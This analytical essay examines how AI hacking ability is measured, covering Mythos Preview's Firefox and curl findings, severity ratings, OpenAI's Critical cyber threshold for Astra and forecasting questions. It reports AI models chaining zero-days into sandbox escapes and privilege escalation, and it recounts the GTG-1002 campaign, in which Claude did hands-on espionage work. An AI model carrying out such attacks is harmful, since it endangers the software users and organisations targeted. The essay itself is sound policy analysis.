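Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data, because software makers had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that makers get to fix a flaw, some makers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the number of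 patches, at all severities, had risen to 629. The low number of patches is weak evidence that the flaws were false, since reviewers had found about nine in ten to be real, but it is much better evidence that a count of findings overstates how much security has improved.

Anthropic hasn't published a total for Mythos Preview's exploits, but its account of the model's work on the Linux kernel suggests how far that total would fall below the number of flaws found. The model found many memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it gained full control by combining two, three or four vulnerabilities into one exploit, so a count of exploits would be lower than a count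 of the flaws they used.

### The 271 bugs in Firefox 150

The Firefox 150 count is the most reliable of the four because Mozilla ran the search, judged the results and fixed every bug, with more than 100 people contributing code. Mozilla shipped fixes for 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla's announcement called the 271 bugs "vulnerabilities". Schneier's (2026) headline, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, used a stronger word. The bugs were zero-days in that nobody at Mozilla had known about them, but many readers will take the word to mean 271 working exploits. Mozilla warns that even a high-severity bug does not necessarily lead to a practical exploit. It rates a bug high-severity when a tool such as AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error that normal browsing could trigger, and it assumes that an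 attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort.

Most such bugs would not be enough to compromise Firefox by themselves. Several of the twelve reports that Mozilla published as examples describe sandbox escapes, which are useful only to an attacker who has already taken over the sandboxed part of Firefox with another bug. Mozilla let the model simulate that takeover by altering Firefox's code inside the sandbox, but a real attacker would have to find the other bug first.

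Counting CVE numbers would make the newer model look far worse than Opus 4.6, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally. Three CVE records for Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs (the 271 and another 45), whereas the Opus 4.6 project produced 22 CVE numbers from 22 bugs.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox exploit experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice. The 181 counts successful attempts, not separate flaws, and is unrelated to Mozilla's 180 high-severity bugs. The attempts used older bugs that Opus had found and Mozilla had already patched, and they targeted Firefox's JavaScript engine rather than the whole browser.

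### What Mythos Preview found in curl

Curl's lead developer had a less impressive experience. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says he accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it. Someone who already had access scanned curl for him instead. The report he received on 6 May covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities.

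curl's security team spent several hours checking the five reported vulnerabilities and confirmed only one, which it planned to rate as low severity. Three were false alarms that described shortcomings curl's documentation already mentions. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms. The report contained no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

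Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found better flaws than earlier tools had. He still thinks that AI tools find security flaws far better than traditional code analysers do, and that any project that hasn't used them will probably find many with them.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that experts disagreed about whether the result reflected badly on the model or well on curl. There is a good case for crediting curl, whose developers had used fuzzers and conventional analysers for years. In the previous eight to ten months, AI scanners, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had also led to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier AI systems had found whatever Mythos Preview could have found.

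But curl still had flaws. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 more, one of them "rather significant". In November, around the time of *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he put the number confirmed so far that year at 81. Unless most of the later ones were in code written after May, the scan missed a fair number. The curl result is therefore evidence of a limit, but it comes from a single scan that someone else set up. More scans or better instructions might have found more.

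### Why one project yields hundreds of bugs and another yields one

The number of flaws a search finds depends on how many the program contains, which depends on its size and on who has searched it before. For example, a hypothetical program with 200,000 lines and one undiscovered flaw per 50,000 lines has four flaws, while one with 20 million lines and one flaw per 20,000 has 1,000. A system that finds a quarter of the flaws in any program would find one in the smaller program and 250 in the larger.

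Earlier searches also remove the easiest flaws first, as Stenberg noted. Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws, of which older tools can find the easiest 50 and a new model can find the easiest 60. The model would find 60 flaws in untouched code but only 10 in code the older tools had already searched, even though its ability is the same in both cases.

Firefox is also one of the most heavily tested open-source programs, so previous scrutiny cannot explain the whole difference between 271 and one. Mozilla built a search system for Firefox, improved it with feedback from the browser's engineers, and ran it on many machines in parallel, while curl received one scan. Mozilla also counts a memory error as a vulnerability based on its symptoms, whereas curl's team considers whether the problem is realistic. Mozilla's rule would probably not have raised curl's count much, because the scan found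 no memory-safety vulnerabilities there.

### What a severity score leaves out

A severity score does not record whether anyone has managed to exploit the flaw or how often the exploit would work. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw that gives a stranger complete control of a server, and Anthropic's dashboard lists that flaw as high severity. The dashboard lists several memory errors in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, one level higher, as critical, although their entries mention no exploit.

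Each severity score also covers only one bug. According to Epoch AI, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could chain low-severity bugs into a high-severity exploit. A team that ignored bugs rated below "high" would have left every bug in such a chain unfixed.

Severity labels vary between organisations. "Critical" is a band of scores in CVSS, but at Mozilla it means a high-severity bug that is public or that attackers are known to be using, so a bug can become critical without any change to the code. Stenberg writes that curl has given up on CVSS, and its security team instead uses its knowledge of the program to choose a rough level.

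The finder of a bug and the software's maintainer may also rate its severity differently. Anthropic records up to three ratings for each bug, from Claude, an outside firm and the maintainer. Garrity calculated that, of the bugs rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but the ratings come from data Anthropic published. The bugs in this comparison may not be typical, because a maintainer's rating usually exists only once there is a public advisory.

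The difference could come from what each side knows and what it stands to gain. The finder of Kennelbook's missing length check sees the faulty function and imagines the worst attacker. The vendor may know that the web server in front of Kennelbook rejects long names, or that only two practices ever switched the feature on. A high rating also makes the finder's discovery more impressive, while a low one spares the vendor some embarrassment and an urgent repair. The vendor generally knows more about how people use the program, so its rating is the better default. Vendors don't always lean toward low ratings. Mozilla, for example, deliberately assumes the worst about memory errors.

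### Why neither the total nor the best find measures ability

The number of vulnerabilities found depends on how much someone spends looking for them. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published far more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in spring 2026 than in 2025, with the number 142% above the earlier average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to searching for vulnerabilities. Older models might have found many of the same ones with that budget, so Epoch could not tell how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview.

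How much better one model looks than another also depends on whether crashes or exploits are counted. In Anthropic's test of about 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. In the Firefox exploit experiment, Mythos Preview had about 90 times as many successes as Opus 4.6.

Reporting only the single best find has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the failures. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a spectacular discovery, ten runs have about a 1% chance of producing at least one, while 1,000 runs have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A spectacular find may therefore reflect a large budget. It may also be famous without being especially dangerous. Anthropic showcased a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that years of fuzzing had missed, but its researchers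 did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. Models much weaker than Mythos Preview could also recognise some of its famous finds when researchers showed them the right code.

A better measure is the success rate on the same targets, with the same budget and a stated stage. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It could not make a similar estimate for finding flaws in source code, because no benchmark for that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

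### A hypothetical funnel from 1,000 reports

Suppose a company's AI system sends 1,000 reports to the makers of booking programs like Kennelbook. The shares in this example are made up, although the first is close to the share of Anthropic's findings that reviewers confirmed.

| Stage | Share that passes | Number left | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sends reports | – | 1,000 | "AI reports 1,000 flaws in booking software" |
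| Someone reproduces the problem | 90% | 900 | "AI finds 900 bugs" |
| The maker accepts a vulnerability | 50% | 450 | "AI finds 450 vulnerabilities" |
| The maker rates it high, because a stranger could do serious harm through normal use | 50% | 225 | "AI finds 225 serious vulnerabilities" |
| The system writes a working exploit | 20% | 45 | "AI can exploit 45 flaws" |
| The exploit works with standard defences on | 33% | 15 | "AI defeats the defences of booking software 15 times" |

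Every headline is true, but the largest number is 67 times the smallest. The most misleading announcement would combine the two ends of the table, for instance "AI finds 1,000 flaws, including one that gives an attacker complete control", because readers would assume that the other 999 were similar.

Two systems can also rank differently at different stages. A rival company sends 200 reports, of which makers accept 160 and 30 lead to exploits that work with the defences on. The first company has five times as many reports as the rival but half as many exploits that matter to an attacker.

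The later rows also need the number of flaws that somebody tried to exploit. If the first company had run out of money after trying 50 of its 225 serious flaws, it would have about ten exploits instead of 45, even though its system would be no worse at writing them. A zero for exploits could mean that every attempt failed or that nobody tried, as was the case for most of the 271 Firefox bugs.

### Whether a discovery needs an exploit

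Requiring a working exploit would exclude much of what defenders gain from AI. Each of Mozilla's fixes removed something that an attacker might have used, alone or combined with other bugs, whether or not anyone had proved it exploitable. In the Opus 4.6 project, finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, so a defender with a fixed budget may do better to find and fix ten bugs than to prove that one is exploitable. An engineer who tries to judge exploitability may also wrongly dismiss a dangerous bug, which is partly why Mozilla rates bugs by their symptoms.

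Trying to write an exploit can show defenders which bugs are dangerous. For example, Carlini and colleagues admit that from reading the code they might have thought the FreeBSD flaw harmless, because FreeBSD has a standard defence that detects this kind of overflow. But the defence covers only functions that handle text in a particular format, and the faulty function stored its data as numbers. They noticed this only because the model had tried to exploit the flaw. Epoch AI also suspects that skill at writing exploits is part of the reason Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms.

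This is a good reason to build exploits when there are more reports than people can handle, but a discovery without an exploit still has value. A failed attempt can also become outdated as models improve. Mythos Preview could not exploit the Linux kernel over a network in April 2026, but a later model might succeed with the same flaws on any machine that hasn't been updated.

Claims that AI helps defenders need different evidence from claims that it helps attackers. A company that says AI is making software safer should report how many flaws the software's makers accepted and fixed. If it says AI could attack that software, it should show exploits that work with the defences on. OpenAI's safety policy is concerned with attack, since it refers to exploits "of all severity levels". Firefox 150 is one of the strongest results of 2026 for defenders, but it is little evidence of what attackers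 could do, because Mozilla mostly did not test how many of the 271 bugs were exploitable.

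## Capability thresholds written by AI developers

The phrase "of all severity levels" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets out how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. The policy covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

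A model is High under OpenAI's policy if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The policy's examples are automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

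A model reaches Critical by meeting either of two conditions:

- The exploit condition: using tools, the model can find zero-days and develop "functional" exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and do so "without human intervention".
- The attack condition: the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for cyberattacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

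### What each qualifier requires

The policy doesn't say how many systems are "many" or which ones are critical, so the readings below are reasonable but not official.

| Qualifier | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | An exploit that gives the attacker control when someone runs it | A crash, or a written plan for an exploit |
| All severity levels | Working exploits for flaws that range from minor to critical | Exploits for minor flaws only |
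| Many | Successes against a dozen unrelated products | Ten exploits for one browser |
| Hardened | Success against a current version with its usual defences on | Success against an old version, or with defences off |
| Real-world critical systems | Success against software that hospitals, banks or power grids rely on | Success against a simulated network, or against Kennelbook |
| Without human intervention | A log with a goal at the start and no human input before the exploit works | A run in which an expert suggests where to look |
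| Novel | An attack that uses a method defenders have not seen | A known method with a stolen password |
| End-to-end | An attack that runs from the first look at a target to the final objective | An attack that starts inside the network |
| High-level goal | "Get this organisation's client list" | Instructions that name the server, the flaw and the tool |

Read literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that exploited only the most dangerous flaws, although such a model would be more alarming than one that also exploited trivial ones. OpenAI probably meant that the range must include the most serious flaws.

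Unlike the other qualifiers, "many" requires more than one demonstration. An evaluator would have to count the systems for which one exploit meets all the other qualifiers.

The two conditions also cover different abilities. A model could meet the exploit condition in a laboratory without entering anyone's network. The attack condition does not mention zero-days, although OpenAI lists them, along with new ways of controlling compromised machines, as examples of novelty.

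### The Astra decision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold. It made Astra generally available two days later but limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

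The best-known evidence is Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model had five attempts at each flaw and received full marks if any attempt ran commands. It reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting. But OpenAI warns that some of these flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled another published one and used that. Even without this problem, the score would be little evidence that Astra meets the exploit condition, which requires zero-days.

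OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran commands far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days. This is better evidence, but it still covers only one component of one browser.

The strongest evidence comes from long runs against real products on OpenAI's equipment. Experts supervised these runs for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from giving Astra ideas or influencing its research. Astra worked in OpenAI's standard coding harness with web access and up to 64 subagents.

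In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to chain several zero-days into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts found that the tested build lacked some of the public release's defences and asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra found several zero-days in a hardened operating system and within 12 hours had used one to go from an ordinary account to full control.

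Irregular's outside tests were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That appears to contradict OpenAI's results, although the two sets of tests may have used different targets, time limits or standards for "hardened".

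OpenAI does not say which condition Astra met, but most of the published evidence and the company's one-sentence summary of the finding concern the exploit condition. There is good evidence that the exploits were "functional" and "zero-day" and, in the operating-system test, that they were developed "without human intervention". The evidence for "many" is weaker because OpenAI describes only two hardened products in any detail, though it may have tested more. Those two, a browser and an operating system, are arguably critical because so much else depends on them, but they aren't the military and industrial systems mentioned in the policy's explanation of the danger. OpenAI also withheld the product names. The finding is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it from what OpenAI has published.

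There was less evidence for the attack condition. Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests of long attacks, and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. Its later success on AISI's Zero Energy network fits the terms "end-to-end" and "hardened" fairly well, though no security team was watching. That success alone does not show that Astra's strategy was novel.

### "Without a person guiding each step"

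The policy's wording is "without human intervention". In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, used the same words with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and OpenAI used them again in its *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch.

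The newer wording is much easier to satisfy. It doesn't allow a person to direct every step, but it does allow them to direct half. A person may also choose the target, approve each action or check the results, because none of these counts as guiding. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would meet the newer wording, since its operators made only a few critical decisions about each target, but not the policy's wording, because they intervened at every major stage.

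For Astra, the difference matters most in the browser test. Between the two runs, people noticed that the build was too weak and set a new task. They did not tell the model how to do it, but they did intervene between the original goal and the exploit that worked on the official release. A strict evaluator could count the 12-hour run as a separate success that started from the earlier exploit, while a stricter one would want a run that began with the official release and needed no correction.

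The summary also leaves out "functional", "all severity levels" and "critical", and changes "hardened" to "well-protected". It replaces the policy's term "tool-augmented" with the phrase "with the right tools and access", which makes clear that an ordinary customer cannot get the same results. The September announcement and the system card both print the two conditions, so OpenAI was not hiding the stricter wording. The summary reads like a paraphrase for the general public, but it was the version reporters heard, and someone who knows only that version could think OpenAI had set a lower threshold than it did.

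### Autonomy or help for attackers

Other developers define cyber danger differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a single critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough "uplift" with high-impact attacks to increase expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The level measures help given to people and doesn't specify whether a person steers the model.

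The two approaches can classify the same model differently. Suppose that, without AI, criminals have a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If a chatbot that only answers questions raises the chance to 3%, it adds $2 billion in expected harm and might reach Google's level, although it cannot attack anything by itself. Now suppose an agent can break into hardened targets alone, but costs so much to run that only governments with equally good human hackers can afford it. It might meet OpenAI's attack condition while adding almost nothing to expected harm.

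Google also sets an alert threshold, a warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as saying that the model had reached the alert threshold but did not provide enough uplift to reach the critical level.

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 3.4, in effect since July, lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. The weapons thresholds measure help given to people, and the sabotage threshold partly measures autonomy. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which sorts models into capability tiers.

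| Policy | Cyber threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | Mainly automation, because it lets attackers do more |
| OpenAI, Critical | Meets the exploit condition or the attack condition | Autonomy, along with the difficulty of the target |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Help given to attackers |
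| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None in its main policy | Neither |

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* also defines its weaponisation thresholds by uplift. OpenAI uses both autonomy and uplift, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber offence partly as lowering the barriers for malicious actors. Only OpenAI has announced a Critical model, but this doesn't show that the model is more autonomous than those of OpenAI's rivals. Google could have an equally autonomous model and no reason to announce it, because its policy sets thresholds by a different criterion.

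### A decision about safeguards

A company can have good reason to treat a model as dangerous even if it believes the model probably isn't. If safeguards would prevent the whole loss expected from releasing a model that has reached the threshold, they are worth applying when that loss, multiplied by the probability that the model has reached the threshold, is greater than their cost. If the safeguards cost $100 million and the expected loss is $5 billion, the company should apply them at any probability above 2%. At 3%, it should apply them even though the statement "this model has reached the threshold" would have a 97% chance of being false.

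Developers often act on this reasoning. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed the relevant threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December OpenAI said it was planning "as though" each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, which, like Anthropic's statement, was not a finding about what a model could do.

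OpenAI's August statement about Astra was also of this kind. The company said it "cannot rule out" that the model met the threshold, and this uncertainty was enough for it to isolate test environments, encrypt the model and monitor its reasoning. In September, OpenAI reported a finding: it believed the model met the threshold. September is therefore the right date for the milestone, even though many of the precautions began in August.

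The distinction also affected what OpenAI's policy required. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, when it had not yet found that Astra met the Critical threshold, it paused only the Astra activities that lacked the new controls. It had separately stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it restarted its largest paused run on 28 August, four days before it announced the finding. By then OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient, so the change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" probably disrupted development much less than it would have three weeks earlier.

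A finding can also lead to weaker safeguards than the threshold would suggest, depending on what competitors have done. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### The case for vague wording

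Precise thresholds go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and 76% in November, and OpenAI has since retired the tests it used to assess High because its models score too well on them. If the April 2025 policy had defined Critical as a perfect score on a benchmark, a model could have met that definition using memorized knowledge of old flaws. A phrase such as "hardened real-world critical systems" remains meaningful after benchmarks stop being useful.

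Broad wording also lets a company weigh evidence it did not foresee when it wrote the threshold. OpenAI's policy says that decisions reflect "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, so the company could discount ExploitBench and rely more on the browser and operating-system tests. It could also act in August without waiting for proof. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, likewise calls setting and evaluating cyber thresholds challenging.

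### The developer as its own judge

The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer decides what its own terms mean. OpenAI wrote the conditions, ran most of the tests and withheld the details outsiders would need to check them. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Irregular supplied evidence but did not take part in the decision.

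People usually worry that a developer will deny having crossed a threshold. A company whose model had exploited five hardened systems could say that five is not "many", and nobody could prove it wrong. OpenAI instead classified Astra as Critical, despite mixed evidence from Irregular. Such an admission is more believable than a denial because it brings delays and restrictions that a denial would avoid. But calling Astra "our first Critical model" also advertised a product that went on sale two days later.

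OpenAI's policy had also said that the company expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the policy on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra by the two existing conditions, which at least avoided changing the test just before announcing the result. But a developer that sets its own thresholds can rewrite them as its models approach them, which an outside regulator would not allow.

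The other developers have much the same problem. Google DeepMind admits in its policy that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, objects in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the policy relies on internal judgement and does not say when outside experts would take part or what they would see. Anthropic (2026) said in February that to rule out a model having reached its threshold for AI research, it had to make assessments "more subjective than we would like".

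Anthropic's policy says that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and that third parties should ultimately judge whether a safety case is adequate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for rules requiring independent evaluation of the most advanced models, including for cyber risk. However, Anthropic itself promises a full outside review only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, or when its oversight trust asks for one, so exceptional hacking ability alone would not trigger a review.

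A developer can keep a broad threshold and still publish how it applied that threshold, which would avoid much of the conflict between flexible wording and outside scrutiny. For Astra, OpenAI could say which condition the model met, how many hardened systems it attacked, how many it attacked successfully, and how often a person stepped in. These facts would not identify a vulnerable product, but they would let outsiders dispute whether the number of systems counts as "many".

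## How question wording decides whether a forecast comes true

OpenAI decides what "many" means in its own policy, and someone has to make the same kind of decision for every forecast question about AI hacking. Two questions that both seem to be about whether AI can find flaws by itself may depend on different things, such as how a software maker words its credits or whether a company keeps its old rating scale.

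### A market about who gets the credit

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability* has a deadline of the end of 2026. It resolves yes if an AI agent is "credited in a CVE report as having autonomously discovered" a new vulnerability. The criteria add four rules:

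- The flaw must have a CVE number.
- The AI must have found it through its own analysis and not just assisted a human.
- The flaw must be in a real deployed system, so puzzle exercises and deliberately vulnerable programs don't count.
- A fuzzer that uses AI counts only if it does "novel reasoning about attack surfaces".

The market's creator, an account that Manifold labels as an AI agent, put the chance at about 55% and bought "yes" at 49%. The creator thought the capability was "nearly there" and that the question was about "attribution norms more than capability". The main obstacle was that a human researcher might take the credit and describe the AI as a tool. The creator expected researchers to credit their agents anyway, because doing so makes for a better paper.

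The wording made this obstacle larger than necessary. CVE records can name a finder, but they have no standard way to indicate that the finder worked autonomously. If the wording were read strictly literally, the market might never resolve yes, however good AI became.

One trader asked whether a flaw would count if a human reported it but credited the agent with finding it, perhaps only in a blog post. Under a clarification dated 14 February 2026, it would, provided the agent "demonstrably" did the core discovery work. A blog post or paper is enough evidence. The market's title still includes the words "discover and report", although the agent no longer has to report anything.

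By 19 April the price had risen to 90%. Manifold still listed the market as open at 90% on 10 June, and there is no record of it resolving since then. Only 17 people had traded, so the price is weak evidence of informed opinion.

### Findings that may already have settled it

The criteria set a deadline for the credit but no start date for the discovery, so findings from 2025 count on a plain reading. On 3 November 2025, Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.1 and iPadOS 26.1* (2025) credited "Google Big Sleep" with finding five flaws in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, all of which have CVE numbers. Apple named no person alongside Big Sleep, although it credited a Google employee by name for another WebKit flaw on the same page. BTW Media took similar credits in the Safari release notes as a sign that Big Sleep was no longer only a research demonstration.

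Three months before the clarification, one of the world's largest software makers had therefore already given an AI agent sole credit for several CVEs, so the obstacle that worried the market's creator had largely disappeared.

A resolver could dispute this conclusion for two reasons. First, Apple's credit line doesn't describe how Big Sleep worked, and it would be worded the same if an engineer had told the agent which file to examine, so a careful resolver would also need Google's account of the search. Second, a resolver might infer an unwritten start date, reasoning that nobody writes a question about something that has already happened.

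A finding from 2026 avoids the second problem. In March, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-21536, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that XBOW, "a fully autonomous AI penetration testing agent", discovered it. XBOW had no access to the source code. Waisman (2026), in *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW*, presented this as a first for an autonomous AI.

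Even here, the answer could depend on where the resolver looks. Microsoft credited XBOW in its monthly release, but none of the Microsoft records Syed examined in the CVE catalogue included a credit. The release is enough under the clarified rules, so the market probably should have resolved yes by March. Much of the remaining 10% in April may have reflected doubt about the resolver rather than about AI.

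### A question settled by a company's rating

A question can avoid arguments about autonomy by relying on a rating that somebody else publishes. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that an AI system had scored Medium or higher for cybersecurity risk before safeguards. OpenAI's scale then had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical.

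The median forecast on the survey question was 60%. OpenAI still rated o3-mini Low, but in February 2025 its *Deep research system card* gave the company's web-research agent the first Medium rating, and the question resolved yes. A copy of the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, drew eight forecasters and also resolved yes.

Nobody had to interpret "autonomously" to answer the question, but the answer is little evidence about real hacking. The rating was based on more than 100 public puzzle exercises. Without web access, the model solved 47% of the professional-level ones, with 12 attempts at each. With web access it solved 70%, but it sometimes found the solutions online. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or answers, the model's success rate on a single attempt with web access fell from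 29.6% to 17.7%. The company wrote that such exercises "are not representative of how cyber operations are conducted".

The timing was also lucky, because seven weeks after the first Medium rating, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the scale to High and Critical. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that the company would no longer distinguish between low and medium risk. OpenAI's first system card under the new rules, for o3 and o4-mini, reported only that neither model reached High. If the first Medium model had arrived in May instead of February, it would not have received that rating, and the survey's organisers would have had to decide how to handle the question.

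In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues said that the questions on two other risks, persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion and now tracked the weapons threats differently. In Epoch AI's final results, the persuasion question has no answer, but the weapons question resolved as yes.

Changing an ambiguous result to a yes affects forecasters' scores. Under the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 30%, the median for the weapons question, receives no penalty if the organisers cancel the question, 0.09 if the answer is no and 0.49 if it is yes.

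When a question relies on published results, forecasters also have to predict what companies will publish. The survey asked them to predict the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI read the forecasters' explanations and found that many had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because they might draw scrutiny. Scoring the result as 82% also required a small ruling, because Anthropic had run only 39 of the 40 tasks, as Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, pointed out. Its model solved 32, which is 82% of 39 but 80% of 40.

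### "An important causal role"

The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a looser prediction for 2025, which he listed under low confidence. He thought generative AI might well play "an important causal role" in a large-scale cyberattack that year, and a prediction that something might well happen can hardly turn out false.

Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025) is a yes-or-no question about whether such an attack would occur by the end of 2025. In November 2025, three forecasters gave it a 19% chance. No outcome is on record.

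The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed that same month, shows how hard the question would be to settle. Claude did most of the hands-on work, so its role was surely important in the ordinary sense. Whether it caused the attack is less clear if a cause must be something the attack could not have happened without, because a larger human team could have done the same work. "Large-scale" is also hard to judge, because the attackers targeted many organisations but entered few, and there was no public estimate of the damage.

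### Three conditions in one attack

The research organisation RAND ran a forecasting platform whose questions had much longer rules. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened in December 2025 with a deadline of 1 July 2026. A single attack had to meet three conditions:

- It made substantial use of AI.
- A government, a major security firm or a similar body attributed it to a state or a state-linked group.
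- It disrupted critical infrastructure in one of 19 listed countries.

Few attacks meet all three conditions, though each is fairly easy to meet alone. AI-written phishing messages were enough for the first, as was credible reporting that called the attack "AI-assisted". A two-hour outage could satisfy the third. The GTG-1002 campaign, described in the question's background section, would not have counted because the rules excluded espionage that disrupted nothing. The ransomware agent JADEPUFFER caused damage, but nobody had linked it to a state.

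The 67 forecasters ended at 4%, and the question resolved no. A forecaster could give 4% and still be almost certain that states would use AI in attacks. Suppose a forecaster was 99% sure of such attacks, but gave a 20% chance that one would disrupt infrastructure in a listed country and a 20% chance that such a case would become public in time with both the state and the AI identified. The forecast would be 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 4%.

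The deadline made the last of these harder. The RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved the question on the day it closed, but investigators often need months to identify an attacker. Anthropic took two months to publish its findings on GTG-1002.

### The UK's judgement on fully automated attacks

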